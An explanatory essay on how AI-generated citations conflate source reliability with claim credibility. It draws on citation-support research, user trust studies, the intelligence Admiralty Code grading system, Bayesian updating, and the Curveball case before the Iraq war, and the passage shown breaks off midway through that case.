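# Keeping source reliability and claim credibility apart in AI-generated citations

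## What a citation can tell a reader

AI assistants that search the web usually cite pages for the sentences in their answers with links, often shrunk to numbers or icons. A reader deciding whether to believe a cited sentence has to weigh both source reliability and claim credibility. Source reliability is how far one can trust a source in general, judging by its record, competence and access to the facts. Claim credibility is how likely a particular claim is to be true, judging by its plausibility, its fit with other evidence and independent confirmation. Because good sources sometimes publish false claims and bad sources publish many true ones, intelligence services have long had analysts grade the source and the report separately, but a link in an AI answer gives neither grade.

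In a hypothetical example, someone asks an AI assistant about a drug and gets the answer "This drug halves the risk of stroke", with a link to a page on a hospital's website. The page does contain that sentence, and nobody has lied or faked a document, but the hospital's web editor took the sentence from a press release about one small study.

The link gets into the answer through a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A language model working alone writes from patterns it learned in training and can produce a fluent sentence that no source supports. With retrieval, the system first turns the user's question into one or more search queries, and a search engine returns matching pages. The system then adds passages from those pages to the model's input, and the model writes an answer and marks which page goes with which sentence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides the process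 into seven stages, from building the search index to displaying the sources so that readers can check the claims. In Google's example for developers, the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, and the answer has two sentences, one linked to Al Jazeera and the other to UEFA, the sport's European governing body.

### Four questions about one link

A reader of the drug answer could ask:

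1. Does the cited page exist, and did the claim come from it?
2. Does the page contain what the answer attributes to it?
3. Is the source reliable?
4. Is the claim true?

In this example, the page exists and contains the sentence, and the hospital is probably a good source on most medical matters. Nobody yet knows whether the drug halves the risk of stroke, because one small study can't settle that. Changing one or two details at a time makes the answers differ more.

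Suppose a model claims that a drug works and cites a hospital web page whose address it made up. The link leads nowhere, but the drug may still work, and large trials may have shown this years ago. A dead link also doesn't prove that the model invented the address, since the hospital may have deleted a page that supported the claim. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) separate invented addresses from pages that have gone offline by checking whether the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, holds a copy. They treat made-up quotations and bibliographic entries as further failures, which a test of web addresses won't catch.

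A cited page can also exist but have played no part in the answer. Suppose the model wrote the sentence about the drug from memory, and the system then searched for a page that matched it. The hospital page it found agrees word for word, but the claim didn't come from there. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, created citations for an experiment this way by running a chatbot's finished answer through Google Search and attaching the top results. Readers can't tell from the screen that a citation was added afterwards, which matters if they are trying to trace an error. Adding it afterwards also makes the citation weaker evidence, because a search for pages that resemble a sentence will tend to find pages that agree with it.

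Suppose the hospital page is about patients who have already had one stroke, and the answer drops that condition. The page is real, the model used it, and the hospital is as trustworthy as before, but the page doesn't support the sentence. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger case of the same failure, from a study of 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot assistant inside a web browser. One participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and approved of a link because the address ended in "org.uk" and the page seemed to come from a trust in Britain's National Health Service. The page was about a training course on how to talk with people in distress, which had "thyme" in its name as part of an acronym. The mismatch raised a doubt, but the participant still thought the statements about thyme were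 probably correct because they sounded logical.

A poor source can also make a true claim, as when an online shop that sells a drug correctly copies out the result of a large and careful trial. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Verified Misguidance*. They asked ten search-equipped models a question about vitamin A in fish oil, and all ten reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while those of Google and Perplexity cited marketing blogs. Across all the answers they collected, Seo and colleagues found that failures to choose a suitable kind of source and failures to use that source faithfully occur independently, so a good result on one is no reason to expect a good result on the other.

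In the variation that is hardest to spot, the story stays the same, but the small study got its result by chance. The hospital is still careful, the page is real, and the answer repeats it faithfully.

### Citation support

Researchers who check AI citations mostly measure citation support, which means whether the cited page backs the citing sentence. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this into a test. A sentence passes if an ordinary reader would agree with it after "According to" and the name of the page are added to the front. "According to the hospital page, this drug halves the risk of stroke" passes if the page contains that claim, even if the drug does nothing.

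The sentence being tested has to make sense by itself, so the checker first fills in whatever the conversation left out. For example, "he was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The page need not contain the same words. A paragraph with Harrison's date of birth and the month of the album's release is enough, since a reader can work out his age. Harder cases depend on background knowledge that one reader has and another lacks, so deciding whether a page supports a sentence also takes judgement, though the question is much narrower than whether the sentence is true. Rashkin and colleagues explicitly took the source as given and left its quality, and the factual truth of the sentence, to other measures.

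### Where the claim started

The hospital passed on a claim that it had not measured itself. A claim's origin is where someone first made or observed it, which here is the small study. A relay is any later page or report that passes the claim on. The press release and the hospital page are relays, and so is the AI answer, which somebody may paste into the next document. The lineage is the whole chain of relays from a report back to its origin. The link in the answer goes back only one step, to the hospital, so the reader has to find the other steps alone.

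A hospital may be an excellent source on how its own patients fared, but when it republishes a press release, it is only as reliable as its web editor's checking, and the editor may not have checked anything. Even readers who trust the hospital therefore need to know where the claim originated.

Suppose the assistant adds two more links, to a newspaper and a pharmacy chain, and both worked from the same press release. The answer now has three citations but still only one origin. Sources are independent if they gathered their information separately, so that an error in one does not cause the same error in the other. A second research team that ran its own trial on its own patients would be independent of the first. The newspaper is not independent if its reporters had only the press release, however good they are. People overlook this even when they set out to check an answer. Several of the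 participants whom Seymour and colleagues interviewed said they would verify Copilot's answers with a web search, yet most of the group thought Copilot had got the answers from a web search.

### A warning from 2022

Developers of AI systems that cite sources knew early on that a claim can be supported by a source and still be false. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind presented GopherCite, a language model trained to back each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a page found through Google Search. The abstract of the paper, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, ends by warning that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

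GopherCite's developers tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the drink that mentions the advertising slogan. Human raters marked this false answer as plausible and supported. Raters judged 59.3% of the system's TruthfulQA answers to be both supported and plausible, but only 22.2% of the same answers to be both truthful and informative. Under the raters' instructions, which were stricter than the "according to" test, an answer that the rater knew was false did not count as supported. Raters still marked the "wings" answer as supported, and their comments suggest that they saw the problem but based their judgment on the quotation.

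Menick and colleagues also saw a deeper difficulty, which is that hardly anyone has written a page explaining that Red Bull does not make wings grow. A system that must quote something can therefore quote only the slogan, which supports the false answer. They also stated that GopherCite passed documents to the model regardless of their source, with no step for handling untrustworthy ones, and that their method did not guarantee that the model based its answer on the quotation.

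The warning applies to stronger models too, even though GopherCite is long obsolete and current models would not be misled by the slogan. A more capable model will quote a mistaken hospital page more accurately, but the reader will get only an accurate quotation unless something in the system also judges the page and the claim.

### What the link records and what readers take from it

In Google's and OpenAI's developer APIs, a web citation consists of an address, a title and the position in the answer to which it belongs. Anthropic adds a short passage from the page, which helps a reader check whether the page supports the claim without leaving the answer. None of these fields records how reliable the source is or how likely the claim is to be true. OpenAI's visible links are often only some of the pages the model consulted, and the full list is in a separate field.

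A reader can learn from a link, at most, whether a page exists and whether the claim came from it. But people read the link as a sign that the claim is true, and companies have some interest in their reading it that way. Google's documentation, for example, lists citations among the benefits of search as a way to "build user trust".

The experiment by Ding and colleagues is the most direct evidence for this reading. In it, 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in the replies, which came with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had replaced the links with random ones from other people's questions, although random links raised it less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The interviews by Seymour and colleagues also support this reading. On matters of fact, participants trusted links whatever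 site they led to, and in most cases they looked no further once they saw a citation. All 20 participants came from one university, where people may think more highly of citations than people elsewhere do.

A much larger experiment found a smaller effect. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, in some cases with source icons beneath it. The icons had small effects on trust, and ratings were often no different from those of people who saw no icons. The two results may be compatible, because Ding's participants had asked about something they wanted to know and could inspect the links, while Warren's participants could not open the icons in a screenshot. Still, how much a citation raises trust is an open question, and it would be wrong to assume that the effect is always large. Warren and colleagues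 also interviewed eight users, one of whom said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". It is reasonable to infer from a link that research was done, but that does not establish that the claim is true.

What people say about checking AI citations differs from what they do. In a survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, all but 39 said they verify AI answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the AI's own sources was among the most common methods. When Ding and colleagues recorded mouse movements instead, participants checked a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one. Those who checked also trusted the answers less, though doubt may well have prompted the check. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems,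 a task that should encourage people to open sources. The students seldom hovered over a reference, clicked even less often, and were mostly well satisfied with the answers. The sample is very small, but people who aren't asked to judge accuracy seem unlikely to check more.

A respected name on the link may make readers even less likely to check. In *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026), the AOP, a British trade body for online publishers with an interest in clicks, reported that the more people trust a source, the more willing they are to accept the AI answer without visiting that source. In the drug example, readers who trust the hospital would therefore be less likely to visit its page, the only place from which they could have traced the claim to a press release and a small study.

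## How intelligence analysts grade the source and the report separately

An intelligence officer passing on the hospital's claim that the drug halves the risk of stroke would attach two grades: a letter from A to F for how much the officer trusts the hospital, and a number from 1 to 6 for how likely the officer thinks the claim is to be true. The hospital might get a B, for a source that is usually right. The claim might get a 3, "possibly true", because it agrees with some of what doctors know about similar drugs but no other team has repeated the study. The officer would write B3 beside the claim, so readers would know that the officer had more confidence in the hospital than in the claim.

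Intelligence services call this two-part grade the Admiralty Code, or the NATO system. Britain's Naval Intelligence Division, part of the Admiralty, developed it during the Second World War. Ewen Montagu, who served in the Division, later credited the idea to its director, John Godfrey. NATO and the US Army adopted the code, and its wording has changed slightly since. The labels below are those the US Army used in the 1970s, and the criteria paraphrase a later Army manual for soldiers who collect information from people.

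| Grade | Label | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about the source's authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a record of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubts; mostly valid information in the past |
| C | Fairly reliable | Doubts, but some valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubts, but some valid information in the past |
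| E | Unreliable | No authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a record of invalid information |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Too little information about the source for any grade |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Logical, consistent with other information, with confirmation from independent sources |
| 2 | Probably true | Logical and consistent with other information, but without confirmation |
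| 3 | Possibly true | Reasonably logical, agrees with some other information, but without confirmation |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | Possible but not logical; no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | Not logical; other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No basis for assessing the information |

### Who gives the grade and who reads it

The person who grades a report and the person who uses it are often strangers. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, call the two steps encoding and decoding. Someone near the point of collection encodes what they know about the source and the claim as a two-character grade, such as A3. An analyst who had no part in the grading, and who may never learn the source's name, then has to rely on that grade and decode it. The user of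 an AI answer with citations is in the analyst's position, but nobody has graded the sources or the claims.

F and 6 are easy to misread because they come last on their scales, but the lowest grades are E and 5. An E goes to a source that has been wrong or dishonest in the past, and a 5 goes to a claim that conflicts with other information. An F means the grader has no record to judge the source by, as with someone who has never reported before and may turn out to be excellent. A 6 means the grader has nothing to compare the claim with.

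The number 1 is the only credibility grade that depends on more than a claim's content. Even if a report is logical and agrees with everything on file, the grader should stop at 2 until an independent source confirms it. A competent fabricator will invent plausible claims, and an honest source who reads the same newspapers as the grader will tend to say things that fit. Comparing the report with existing information won't reveal either error, but a source who gathered the information separately might.

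An older NATO standard described the grade more loosely, as information from a different source than the existing information on the same subject. A newspaper's rewrite of the hospital's press release would meet that standard but not the Army's criteria, which require the confirming sources to be independent. Under the Army's criteria, the drug claim would stay at 3 however many outlets repeated the press release, but a second trial on other patients could move it to 1. To apply this rule, a grader has to know where the information in each report came from, which is often not clear from the report itself. Before the Iraq war, reports from a defector code-named Curveball looked better confirmed than they were.

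### Working through A5, E1 and F6

The code is most useful when one of the two grades is high and the other is low. Suppose an agent who has watched a harbour for years, and has nearly always been right, reports that a battleship left port this morning. Photographs from the same morning show the ship at its berth. The report is graded A5, because the grader doesn't lower the agent's grade for one strange report or raise the claim's grade because of the agent's record. A reader who sees A5 knows that something needs explaining. Perhaps the agent saw a different ship, the photographs carry the wrong date, or somebody has started feeding the agent false information.

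Now suppose a known fabricator reports that the ship has left, and two lookouts on different stretches of coast, who have no contact with each other, have each seen it at sea. The grade is E1. The claim is about as credible as a claim can be, but that is because of the lookouts, and the reader would believe it without the fabricator's report. Keeping the E also helps later readers, who might otherwise rate the fabricator more highly because he was right once.

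In the last case, a stranger with no track record as a source walks into an embassy and describes a weapons factory that appears nowhere in the files, so the report is graded F6. The sensible response is to find out more about the stranger and look for the factory, but a reader who took F6 to mean "worthless" would throw the report away. If inspectors later find the factory where the stranger said it was, the claim's grade moves to 1, and the stranger has one true report that counts towards a reliability grade.

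### What "accuracy" meant

The US Army used to call the number an "accuracy" rating, which can be confusing because in everyday speech an accurate report is one that faithfully passes on what somebody said or saw. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) explains that the Army's combat intelligence manual defined accuracy as how likely the reported fact was to be true, judged against "all other available information", regardless of how faithfully someone had reported it.

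The everyday sense of "accuracy" is close to citation support. If three large trials had found no effect, a sentence copied word for word from the hospital's page would have perfect citation support, but an Army officer would give it a 5 for accuracy. A reader of both literatures can therefore mistake a high citation "accuracy" score for evidence that the claim is true.

The manual told officers to judge a source's reliability mainly from experience, by estimating how often its reports turn out to be true. Both grades therefore concern truth. The letter summarises how often the source's past reports were true, and the number is a judgement about whether the present one is. This overlap causes most of the problems that follow.

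### Do graders keep the two apart?

The best-known field evidence comes from an exercise in the 1960s, when the US Army was building a computer system to handle battlefield messages. J. D. Baker, J. M. McKendry and D. J. Mace examined the messages that two divisions filed over seven days, and published their findings in 1968. By Samet's account, 87% of the grades paired a letter and a number that hold the same place on their scales (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and B2 alone made up 74% of all grades. With 36 possible combinations, graders who weighed the source and the claim separately should have produced more mismatches. *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems*, a 1969 summary by Ringel, Baker and colleagues, gives B2's share as three-fourths.

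One explanation is that officers graded the source and then gave the claim the matching number, such as a 2 for a B, without further thought. Kelly and colleagues cite *The structure of combat intelligence ratings* (Miron, Patten and Halpin, 1978) as some evidence that graders may use the source's reliability as a cue to the claim's credibility, but not the reverse. If so, the number provides almost no information beyond what the letter already gives.

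The exercise may also have included few cases where the source and the report deserved different grades. According to Ringel and colleagues, these short battlefield reports nearly always came from the Army's own patrols and front-line troops, who would normally be graded usually reliable and their reports probably true. They also noted that scripts for training exercises rarely include ambiguous or deliberately deceptive information. A week without such information will produce few E1s and A5s even if every officer grades carefully. The 87% is therefore good evidence that the grades carried little information in that exercise, but weaker evidence that the officers couldn't have judged source and claim separately if they had needed to.

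Grading went badly in other ways too. Officers who filed reports on plain paper instead of the standard form left the grades out altogether, although the new computer system would reject any message without them. Baker and Mace later compared the grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the school's own answers. The officers differed from the school on reliability about one time in seven and on accuracy nearly half the time. The researchers also tried a flow chart of yes-or-no questions for choosing the letter and number, but it improved neither speed nor correctness. Ringel and colleagues concluded that intelligence staff in the field didn't have time for the scheme even with the decisions laid out for them.

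Samet then studied the question directly with 37 US Army captains near the end of a course for intelligence officers. He had excluded 12 others because their answers were incoherent. In one task, the captains imagined that a computer fault had erased one of a report's two grades, and they estimated the chances of each possible missing grade, such as a 4 when the source had a B. Ten captains answered as if the letter carried no information, giving every number one chance in six. The other 27 thought the matching number was most likely and that the chances fell steadily with distance from it.

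Samet counted the ten as the ones who followed the manual, which called for independent ratings. The manual required officers to reach each grade without relying on the other, but the task measured whether they thought the two grades were statistically unrelated. Even if officers grade separately, their letters and numbers will tend to match, because reliable sources are right more often than unreliable ones. Anyone who had seen a week of real grades, three-quarters of them B2, would have reason to think B5 less common. So the 27 may have had a realistic picture of how grades turn out.

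A question at the end of the study is more relevant to the manual's purpose. Samet asked the captains whether they could truly make the two judgements independently for a single report, and 24 said no.

The same task revealed a problem with "cannot be judged". Given a source graded F, the 27 captains put the chance of a 1 at only 9% on average, of a 5 at 21%, and of a 6 at 27%. This steady rise suggests that they read the letters as a ranking from best to worst and treated F as one step below E, though they may have expected unknown sources to bring poor information.

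### What readers make of the two grades

Samet also tested how the captains interpreted ratings. The captains imagined that the enemy would attack one of two camps and that they had two reports, each naming a different camp. One report had the better letter and the other the better number, such as A3 and C1. Across 100 such pairs, the captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time, and 78% when they repeated the task two weeks later. Only one captain mostly chose the report with the better letter both times.

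The pattern was the same when he asked for probabilities. On average, the captains gave an attack a 96% chance of happening when the report was graded A1 and a 14% chance when it was graded E5. The mismatched grades fell in between, at 75% for E1 and 38% for A5. A drop of two letters lowered their confidence in a report about as much as a drop of one number.

The captains largely agreed on the order of the grades but not on what any grade meant. "Fairly reliable" meant a 40% chance of truth to one captain and 80% to another, and "possibly true" had the same range. If the grader means 80% and the reader assumes 40%, the reader will think a report worth acting on is probably false, and neither will notice the misunderstanding.

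Kelly and colleagues asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States to judge grades such as A5 or C1 with no report attached. Participants rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. Better letters and better numbers both raised every rating. In accuracy ratings of mirror-image grades, the analysts put E1 above A5 but showed no clear preference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3, and the public showed no clear preference in any of the three pairs.

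This is a much more even balance than Samet found. Kelly and colleagues suggest that his captains may have relied more on the number because they were judging a concrete event, an attack on a camp, while their own participants were judging codes alone. That seems plausible, and if it's right, Samet's study is the better guide to how people treat grades on actual reports. It's hard to be sure, because the studies were 50 years apart and used different questions.

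Trustworthiness was the exception, as analysts gave the higher rating to the combination with the better source in all three pairs, and the public did so in two of the three. Participants gave more weight to the source's grade even though the question was about the information, which had its own grade. Many studies of AI citations ask people how much they "trust" an answer, and some of those people may likewise be reporting what they think of the source. Accuracy ratings were the most consistent predictor of whether participants said they would use the information.

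The same experiments undid an earlier finding that would have counted against separate grades. In 2023, David Mandel and other researchers reported that people judge more consistently when the letter and the number agree. Someone who saw A1 twice gave nearly the same answer both times, while answers to A5 varied more. Since honest separate grading produces more A5s, it would also have made readers less consistent. Kelly and colleagues, including Mandel, suspected that this result came from the scoring rule. The rule tended to register smaller errors when both answers were near the ends of the scale, where answers to A1 and E5 usually fall.

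Under a new rule that mildly penalises extreme answers, the advantage of matching grades disappeared. In both new experiments, and in the old data when the researchers rescored them, people were steadiest on moderate mismatches such as A3 and C1. This doesn't show that mismatches help, because the new rule slightly favours them. A fairer test compares C3 with A5 and E1, since all three attract middling answers. C3 was steadier than both, but only the difference from E1 was statistically significant, and Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

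### Vague criteria, and a single number instead

Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who have studied intelligence analysis for Canada's defence research agency, argued in 2019 that the criteria behind the grades are too vague. In the table, a source with "doubts" gets a C and one with "significant doubts" gets a D, and both have given some valid information in the past. The criteria don't specify how much doubt is significant or how many true reports are enough. One letter also has to cover authenticity, trustworthiness and competence, so an honest observer with poor eyesight and a sharp-eyed liar may get the same grade, though a reader should treat their reports very differently.

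The numbers have problems too. A lack of other information on the subject is one of the criteria for a 4, but it is also the reason for giving a 6. Two careful graders could therefore mark the embassy stranger's claim about the factory differently, one as "doubtfully true" and the other as "cannot be judged". The scale also mixes how likely a claim is with whether other sources confirm it. Samet asked what a grader should do when a few sources confirm one another on something wildly improbable. The label for a 1 fits that claim, which would then rank above a believable claim that only one source has reported. The 2016 NATO version of the scale, which Kelly and colleagues used, labels the top grade "completely credible", so a grader could read it as a degree of belief and forget about confirmation.

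Irwin and Mandel propose, among other things, a list of questions that analysts would routinely ask themselves when evaluating information. The questions are meant to make the two-part grade less arbitrary without replacing it. The failure of the flow chart in the 1960s suggests that better instructions may not be enough, at least for people working in a hurry.

Samet wanted to replace the two grades with one number, the probability that the report is true. The grader would work it out from everything available, including the reliability of the source, other reports for and against, and the circumstances. He based this proposal on his findings that readers let the credibility grade dominate anyway, that the two grades are hard to separate, and that people assign very different probabilities to the same words. A statement such as "a 70% chance that the enemy will attack camp X" is less open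 to differing interpretations. A number also keeps its meaning in translation, an advantage NATO analysts had already pointed out in 1970. Of the 37 captains in his study, 21 favoured a single scale.

Ringel and colleagues had similarly suspected that many intelligence officers already mentally estimate a rough likelihood, then lose information by converting it into one of six categories.

Samet's proposal still made use of the source's record. Intelligence staff would estimate each source's reliability, update the estimate as reports proved true or false, and rely on it when they knew nothing else about a claim. They might keep separate estimates for different kinds of information from the same source. But they would send only the single probability with the report.

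Samet also recognized the main practical difficulty, which is getting graders to give calibrated probabilities. A probability is only useful if it's calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the reports marked 70% turn out to be true. He expected formidable problems in achieving this, and hoped that training with feedback would help.

A deeper objection is that even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't show the reasons behind it. The harbour agent's A5 and the embassy stranger's F6 might both be given a probability near 50%. In the harbour case, strong evidence conflicts and someone should find the error, while in the embassy case there is hardly any evidence and someone should gather more. A reader who has only "50%" can't tell which case it is. If the source later turns out to be a fraud, the reader also can't correct the number without knowing how much of it came from trust in the source.

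A more recent proposal by Icard keeps two dimensions but describes each combination in words. The source can be honest, imprecise or dishonest, and the content can be true, indeterminate or false, which makes nine combinations. This at least separates dishonest sources from imprecise ones. Kelly and colleagues list Icard's proposal among the alternatives that researchers should test against the Admiralty Code.

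### How much one report should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives each of the two judgements a place. It is simplest in terms of odds. A 50% probability is odds of 1 to 1, and a 5% probability is odds of 1 to 19. For a single report, the rule is:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the source would report the claim if it were true, divided by the chance that it would report the claim if it were false. A source that is four times as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false has a ratio of 4. If the reader gave the claim a 50% chance beforehand, the report raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. If the reader gave it 5%, the odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, or about 17%.

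Counting cases shows why the same source has such different effects. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are true, and a source reports 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. It will report 40 true claims and 190 false ones. The source is as discerning as before, but most of its reports are false because there are so many more false claims than true ones.

Under the Army's definition, the letter reflects how often the source's reports have turned out to be true. If our source has mostly reported on matters that were 50–50 beforehand, 80% of its reports will have been true, and it will probably have earned a B. If it then reports something that had a 5% chance, the source is as reliable as before and keeps its B, but the claim is probably false. Samet argued that when no other information is available, the expected accuracy of a report equals the reliability of its source. That holds if the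 claim is of the kind on which the source earned its record, but it can be badly wrong for a startling claim. The hospital that is usually right about routine medical matters may have no comparable record on new drugs that halve the risk of stroke.

A different problem with the grade E is that it would cover both uninformative sources and sources that are usually wrong. A source that repeats anything it hears, true or false, has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its reports should not change the reader's opinion. A source that lies more often than not may have a ratio of one quarter, in which case its report should lower the reader's confidence in a claim from 50% to 20%.

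The rule makes A5 look less paradoxical. Suppose other evidence leaves a 5% chance that the battleship has departed, and the harbour agent is twenty times as likely to report a departure that happened as one that didn't. After the agent reports a departure, the odds that it happened are 20 to 19, or about 51%. The excellent source has made a very unlikely claim about as likely as not, and nobody needs to revise the agent's record or ignore the photographs.

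Readers don't seem to combine the two ratings well in their heads. Under Bayes' rule, a given source should multiply the odds that a report is true by the same factor, whatever the other evidence. Samet's captains gave a report marked 1, with no letter, a 93% chance of being true on average, and adding an E cut the odds to less than a quarter of their previous value. For a report marked 5, adding an E cut the odds only to about three-fifths. These factors are rough, because they come from averages over captains who disagreed a good deal, but the gap between them is large.

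Under the manual's definition of accuracy, it also isn't clear whether the source's own reliability belongs to "all other available information". If it does, the number already gives the overall probability, and an A5 should be no more likely to be true than an E5. The captains put them at 38% and 14%, so they evidently read the number as leaving the source out. That is harmless if the grader left it out too. Suppose the grader didn't. A claim with a 50% chance comes from a source with a likelihood ratio of 4, and the grader, having taken the source into account, marks it "probably true" with 80% in mind. The reader sees a good letter next to a good number and allows for the source again, which takes the odds from 4 to 1 up to 16 to 1, or 94%. One report from one source has now counted twice, before any second source has said a word. (When a second report does arrive, multiplying again is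 right only if it is independent of the first.)

### What "separate" can sensibly mean

Even when analysts grade the source and the report separately, the source's track record is evidence about whether its next report is true. Sometimes it is the only evidence, and an analyst who ignored it on principle would discard useful information. Samet was right about that, and so were the 27 captains who expected good letters for reliability and good numbers for credibility to go together.

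A grader can make and record the two judgements separately. The grader sets aside the source's name, judges how likely the claim is on the other evidence, and writes that down. In a different place, the grader records how good the source is on this kind of subject, and why. Anyone who needs an overall probability, including a later reader, combines the two once and labels the result so that nobody combines them again. This gives decision-makers the single number that Samet wanted and preserves both judgements. It takes more effort than a two-character code, which graders in the 1960s already found too slow.

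Recording the two grades separately is most useful when something changes. Suppose a reader learns that the hospital's web editor copied the stroke claim from a press release. The hospital no longer deserves its B on this point, so the grader can lower the letter to reflect the editor's checking. The number stays the same because the findings of other studies of the drug haven't changed. If a large trial then finds no benefit, the number changes to 5, but the letter doesn't need to change.

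## How repeated and discredited reports passed as confirmation before the Iraq war

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, called a National Intelligence Estimate. They had "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They attributed one of their most alarming claims, that Iraq was making germ agents in mobile plants, to "multiple sensitive sources". The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found neither the weapons nor the plants. President George W. Bush appointed a commission, usually called the WMD Commission, to explain the error. *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of its report, traced the claim about mobile plants almost entirely to one man, codenamed Curveball.

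The agencies also misjudged a report that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger. That case is a good example of circular reporting, in which information from one origin reaches a reader by several routes. The Curveball case is often called circular reporting too, but it fits the description less well. In that case, analysts treated a long series of reports from one source as mounting evidence, accepted other bad sources as corroboration, and kept using a report after colleagues had exposed its source as a fabricator. A check that catches one of these mistakes can easily miss the others.

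### Nobody checked Curveball himself

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer. Germany's intelligence service controlled him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. The Germans questioned him and passed the results to Defense HUMINT, the branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that collects information from people. The Germans would not give the Americans direct access to him, saying he would refuse to speak to Americans. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent almost 100 of his reports to other US agencies.

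Defense HUMINT did not try to find out whether Curveball was telling the truth. One of its officials told the Commission that the service saw itself as just a "conduit" and left the checking to analysts. If the analysts believed the information, the service considered the source validated.

Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence, compared Curveball's story with earlier intelligence, including satellite images. They found it detailed, technically sound and logical, since mobile plants would be a good way to evade UN inspectors. American contractors replicated the design he described, and it worked. This showed that Iraq could have built such a plant, but not that it had.

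In terms of the two-part grade, the analysts judged the information credible (the number) and used that judgment in place of the missing rating of the source's reliability (the letter). The Commission pointed out that analysts can judge only whether a story is consistent, plausible and in keeping with the access the source claims to have. Someone closer to the source has to find out whether he had that access, what he wants, and whether a hostile service controls him.

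In the Estimate, the agencies described Curveball as a defector whom they deemed "credible". They apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but the Commission noted that a lay reader would have taken the word as a judgement of his general reliability.

Several people had doubts about the man. An American officer who managed to meet him in May 2000 found him badly hung over and speaking excellent English, although his handlers had said he spoke none. By early 2001 the handlers were calling him "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. The service was still inclined to believe much of what he said because of its technical detail.

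Satellite images were also evidence against the story itself, as they showed a wall across the path that the mobile plants supposedly used. Analysts dismissed the images, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

The two sides argued about Curveball at a CIA meeting in December 2002. An officer from the division that dealt with his handlers said that nobody had vetted him, and that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the places he described. A WINPAC analyst replied that his reports were detailed, accurate and confirmed by another source. The official who had called the meeting considered the analyst the expert on the case and looked to her for answers.

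The CIA questioned Curveball in March 2004, a year after the invasion, and he could not explain the wall. Travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq during a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed at one of the plants. The CIA withdrew his reports that May.

### One source, a hundred reports

The Commission read some articles on Iraq from the President's Daily Brief, the short collection of intelligence items the president receives each morning. The Commission warned that a "daily drumbeat of reports on the same topic" feels like confirmation, even if every report comes from the same source.

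The system for answering officials' questions added to the repetition. When a senior official asked a briefer to follow something up, the answer typically went out in the same format as the original item. One official's question could therefore produce many new items on a subject, and other officials might take the number of items as a sign of the subject's importance. Analysts further down had a related problem, because they usually couldn't tell from a series of the CIA's own human-source reports whether several people had said the same thing or one person had repeated it.

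A hundred reports from one person are still more useful than a single report, because they give a checker more details to test and more chances to catch a contradiction, as the wall shows. But they can't confirm one another, because a source who invented the plants in one report will repeat the invention in the others.

Between 2001 and 2002 the US more than doubled its satellite photography of suspected weapons sites in Iraq, but the analysts didn't know how large the increase was. They saw more activity at suspected chemical weapons sites and concluded that Iraq was doing more there. The Commission thought that much of the added activity they saw may have come from taking more pictures.

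Curveball's reports also affected judgements about subjects they did not cover. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Then Curveball's reports on biological weapons arrived, and the analysts reasoned that a country hiding one programme was probably hiding the other. A reader of both judgements might have thought that they supported each other, when confidence in the chemical one depended partly on the biological one.

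### Three sources who seemed to confirm him

Curveball provided about a hundred reports on mobile plants, and three other people provided one each. The phrase "multiple sensitive sources" was therefore literally true, but it did not show that almost all the reports came from one person.

One of the three was another asylum seeker, who said in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities for making biological agents. He contradicted this in October 2003. By the time the Commission reported in 2005, Defense HUMINT had not explained why he changed his story or withdrawn his report.

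Another source came to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein. He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories. Within months, intelligence officers judged him a fabricator.

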